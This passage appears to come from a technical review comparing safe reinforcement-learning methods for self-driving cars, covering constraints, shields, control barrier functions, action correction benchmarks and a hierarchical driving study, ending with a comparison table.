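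*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies these methods as soft constraints. The agent can try any action during training and usually becomes safer with experience, but its safety is not formally guaranteed. The advantage of these methods is that they need no explicit model of the car or its surroundings. Krasowski and colleagues recommend them where unsafe actions cause no major damage, which excludes learning on a public road.

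A limit on the average also permits individual crashes. If d is one crash per 100,000 hours, a policy that crashes that often is acceptable. So is a policy that crashes more often in dense traffic but never on an empty road, as long as its average does not exceed d.

Setting d to zero doesn't remove the problem, because the agent still has to estimate how often it crashes. If the true rate is one in a million attempts, estimating it to within 10% takes about 100 million attempts. In the overtaking example, λ would also have to reach 100,000 before it deterred the reckless policy, so the constraint runs into the same problems with rare crashes as the penalty did.

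Average limits suit comfort better, since jerky lane changes are intolerable only when they are frequent. De Cooman and Suykens suggest adding such constraints to their driving policies in future work. Combining hard conditions to prevent collisions with average limits for everything else seems sensible.

### Penalising unpredictable options

Agents that learn their own options can also learn to prefer predictable ones. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, start from the option-critic, a method that learns both the option policies and the termination conditions. They add a penalty for surprise, measured by the temporal-difference error δ, which is the gap between the learning target and the agent's current estimate. The agent maximises

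q(s₀, o₀) − ψ · E[δ²]

where s₀ and o₀ are the starting state and option, and ψ sets how strongly the agent avoids surprises.

One of their tests used a grid of four rooms with a slippery patch. Each step onto the patch earned a random reward between −15 and 15, while ordinary cells earned 0 and the goal earned 50. The patch was no worse than other cells on average, so an ordinary agent had no reason to avoid it. An agent trained with the penalty learned to go around it. In three Atari games, the method also scored higher than the option-critic without the penalty, and in two of them it beat an agent that used single actions.

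But the method lets every option start in any state, and the penalty does not change how the agent learns when to end an option. An option that is about to cause a collision is still available and can keep running.

Surprise is also a doubtful measure of danger on the road. A car ahead can leave the lane unexpectedly without putting anyone at risk. Once the agent has learned to expect a crash, the crash is no longer surprising, so only the ordinary reward discourages it. A rare crash also adds about pr² to the average squared error, the same term that dominates the variance of a crash penalty, so the agent would need a great many attempts to estimate that average.

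### Corrections at every time step

A shield checks each action before the car carries it out. Krasowski and colleagues describe an early example from 2018, which Alshiekh and colleagues built from rules in temporal logic. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If no action on the list is safe, the shield picks a safe one at random from outside the list. The shield must be computed in advance, and this computation grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method works only for small problems.

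Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, has since extended shields to handle delayed observations and added them to cars in realistic driving simulators. The braking criterion does not account for delay.

A safety layer, such as the one in the 2020 lane-change study, does the same job between the agent's network and the car's controls.

**Control barrier functions** apply a gradual limit. The designer finds a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set, then requires that it never fall too quickly:

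dh/dt ≥ −κh

The constant κ controls how closely the car may approach the edge. At h = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so h must not fall further.

The braking criterion offers a simple illustration. Let h be the margin minus Δx_safe, and assume that the car ahead may brake fully at any moment. While the ego vehicle is the faster of the two, its acceleration a must satisfy

a ≤ b · ( κh/v − 1 )

Take b = 6 m/s², v = 28 m/s and κ = 1 per second. With 28 metres to spare, the ego vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 14 metres to spare it must brake at 3 m/s², and with none it must brake fully. De Cooman and Suykens's safety check would let it hold 28 m/s until the spare margin ran out. The barrier function makes braking smoother but restrains the car much earlier. A larger κ reduces that difference.

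When an agent proposes an action that breaks the rule, the software looks for the closest action that satisfies it. For many vehicles this search is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Finding h is harder, especially when obstacles move. The braking margin works for one car ahead, but there is no equally obvious choice of h for a lane change among several cars.

All of these methods can give a hard guarantee of safety during and after training, provided the model covers what the car and traffic actually do.

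### A benchmark of three kinds of correction

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to correct an action. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be unrelated to the original. Projection changes the unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions.

They compared all three methods on two small control problems, balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All three used the same set of safe states. They trained agents with five standard learning algorithms, including DQN and TD3, and ran each combination from ten random starting points.

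Agents with any of the three corrections never left the safe set, while agents without correction still broke the safety limits after their learning had levelled off. On the quadrotor, the harder problem, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the program without a valid solution. Projection also tended to push the agent to the edge of the safe set, which left few safe actions at the next step.

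Results also depended on whether the training data recorded the action the agent proposed or the corrected action the system carried out. If the data records the proposed action without a penalty, the agent gets credit for an unsafe choice that the system corrected. A small penalty for each intervention gave the best results with both replacement and projection, and those agents earned more reward than the average uncorrected agent.

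This gives some support to De Cooman and Suykens's idea of a small penalty for choosing the emergency option, although a highway differs greatly from a quadrotor. The ranking of the three methods may not carry over either. For continuous actions, the benchmark's masking method allowed only a box of safe actions centred on the middle of the full range, so it could exclude many other safe actions. With discrete actions, masking was easy to implement and worked well.

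Two driving studies in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues had different results. Brosowsky and colleagues found in 2021 that an agent learned adaptive cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. In a 2022 study by Wang, an agent with discrete masking reached its goal less often than one with continuous projection. Krasowski and colleagues suspect that the masked agent's three actions were too coarse, which would be a weakness of the action list rather than of masking.

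### Start and stop conditions as a shield

Start and stop conditions act as a shield that checks manoeuvres. De Cooman and Suykens's design combines all three kinds of correction. The start condition is a form of masking, the stop condition leads to replacement, and clipping is a projection.

Checking whole manoeuvres lets the program reject a bad plan sooner. If a truck is driving alongside in the left lane, a shield that checks only the next action can let the self-driving car drift left until it is about to overlap with the truck, then hold it there. The manoeuvre's start condition tests the target position, so the lane change never begins.

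De Cooman and Suykens's check has limited foresight because it does not predict how other cars will move. Their experiments did not measure how much safety it adds.

Having the agent choose between manoeuvres also makes its decisions easier to understand. De Cooman and Suykens point out that a designer could reuse existing cruise control or lane assistance inside the options, so the agent would not have to learn those skills. They also expect familiar manoeuvres to increase public trust, though they did not test this.

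The drawback is that the car can perform only the manoeuvres in its set of options. In Germany, for example, drivers in a traffic jam must move towards the edges of their lanes to leave a corridor for emergency vehicles. De Cooman and Suykens's agent could not deliberately do this, because its lane-change options aim only for lane centres and do not run below 3 m/s. The agent in the 2016 study could at least aim for a lane line.

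Control within each manoeuvre is also coarser, because every full lane change takes about five seconds. De Cooman and Suykens propose a lane-change option with an adjustable duration, which would restore some of that control. The safety check would then have to account for the chosen duration, which their current prediction does not do.

### Safety checks at both levels

*Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, June 2025) describes a design that also applies safety checks to both the manoeuvre and the individual action, but learns the low-level control as well. It trains two policies together. The upper policy chooses a lane and a target point in it once a second, and the program draws a smooth curve to that point. The lower policy chooses steering and acceleration ten times a second, using the curve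 as guidance.

A risk score measures how close the curve comes to surrounding vehicles, giving more weight to the curve's nearer points. If the score is too high, the program picks the most valuable lane choice with an acceptable score. If no choice has an acceptable score, it picks the least risky one.

The lower level has its own correction for when the risk is too high. The program chooses the command with the highest estimated value from the range between the learned command and a cautious rule-based driver's command. That range includes the learned command itself, so the correction can leave a risky action unchanged.

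The upper decision normally lasts a second but ends early if its risk rises from acceptable to unacceptable. This rule closely resembles De Cooman and Suykens's stop condition. However, the risk score is a rule of thumb compared against a threshold, and Jin and colleagues do not prove that a low score means the car can avoid a collision. They also increase the score's weight gradually during training to keep the agent from becoming too timid, so protection is weakest early on, before the agent has learned much.

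They tested the agents in the simulator Highway-Env and in traffic from highD, a dataset of recordings from German motorways:

| Agent | Speed, simulator | Collision rate, simulator | Speed, highD | Collision rate, highD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct steering and acceleration (PPO) | 8.87 m/s | 0.01% | 10.22 m/s | 0.02% |
| Learned choice of manoeuvre, rule-based control | 10.43 m/s | 0.33% | 13.08 m/s | 0.20% |
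| Two learned levels, no safety checks | 12.68 m/s | 0.07% | 16.18 m/s | 0.05% |
| Two learned levels, with safety checks | 12.61 m/s | 0.03% | 16.09 m/s | 0.02% |

The last two rows show that the safety checks cut the collision rate by more than half in both tests and barely reduced speed. Jin and colleagues switched the upper-level and lower-level checks on or off together, so the results do not show which contributed more.

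The single-level PPO agent collided least in the simulator and tied for least on highD, at least partly because it was cautious. It drove much more slowly and made about one lane change per simulated episode, compared with eight for the full system.

The agent in the second row is the most relevant to De Cooman and Suykens's design, because it also chose manoeuvres and left their execution to fixed rules. It had the highest collision rate in the simulator. Dividing driving into manoeuvres does not make it safe without good conditions on when each manoeuvre may start and continue.

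All these rates are useful only for comparing agents within the study. They cannot be shares of the 100 test episodes, because a single crash would already be 1%.

### The methods side by side

The guarantees in this table depend on the accuracy of each method's model and predictions.

| Method | When it acts | Guarantee | What the designer supplies | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | After a crash | None | Size of the penalty | Very noisy if crashes are rare |
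| Limit on average cost | Over many episodes | At best, a limit on the average | A cost and its limit | Agent must experience danger |
| Safe Option-Critic | During training | None | Weight on surprise | Favours predictable options |
| Desires with a constrained planner | Whenever it plans a path | No predicted collision in the next second | Forecasts and hard constraints | Fewer decisions per attempt, less noise |
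| Shield or safety layer | Every time step | Car stays in the safe set | Model of car and traffic | Often faster, but agent may come to rely on it |
| Control barrier function | Every time step | Car stays in the safe set | Vehicle model and a suitable h | Can crowd actions at the safety limit |
| Two learned levels with risk checks | Every second and every 0.1 seconds | None | Risk score, threshold, cautious driver | Protection grows during training |
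| Start and stop conditions with action bounds | Before a manoeuvre and at every time step | No collision with a car ahead in the same lane | Braking criterion and list of manoeuvres | Fast with hybrid options, slow with single ones |
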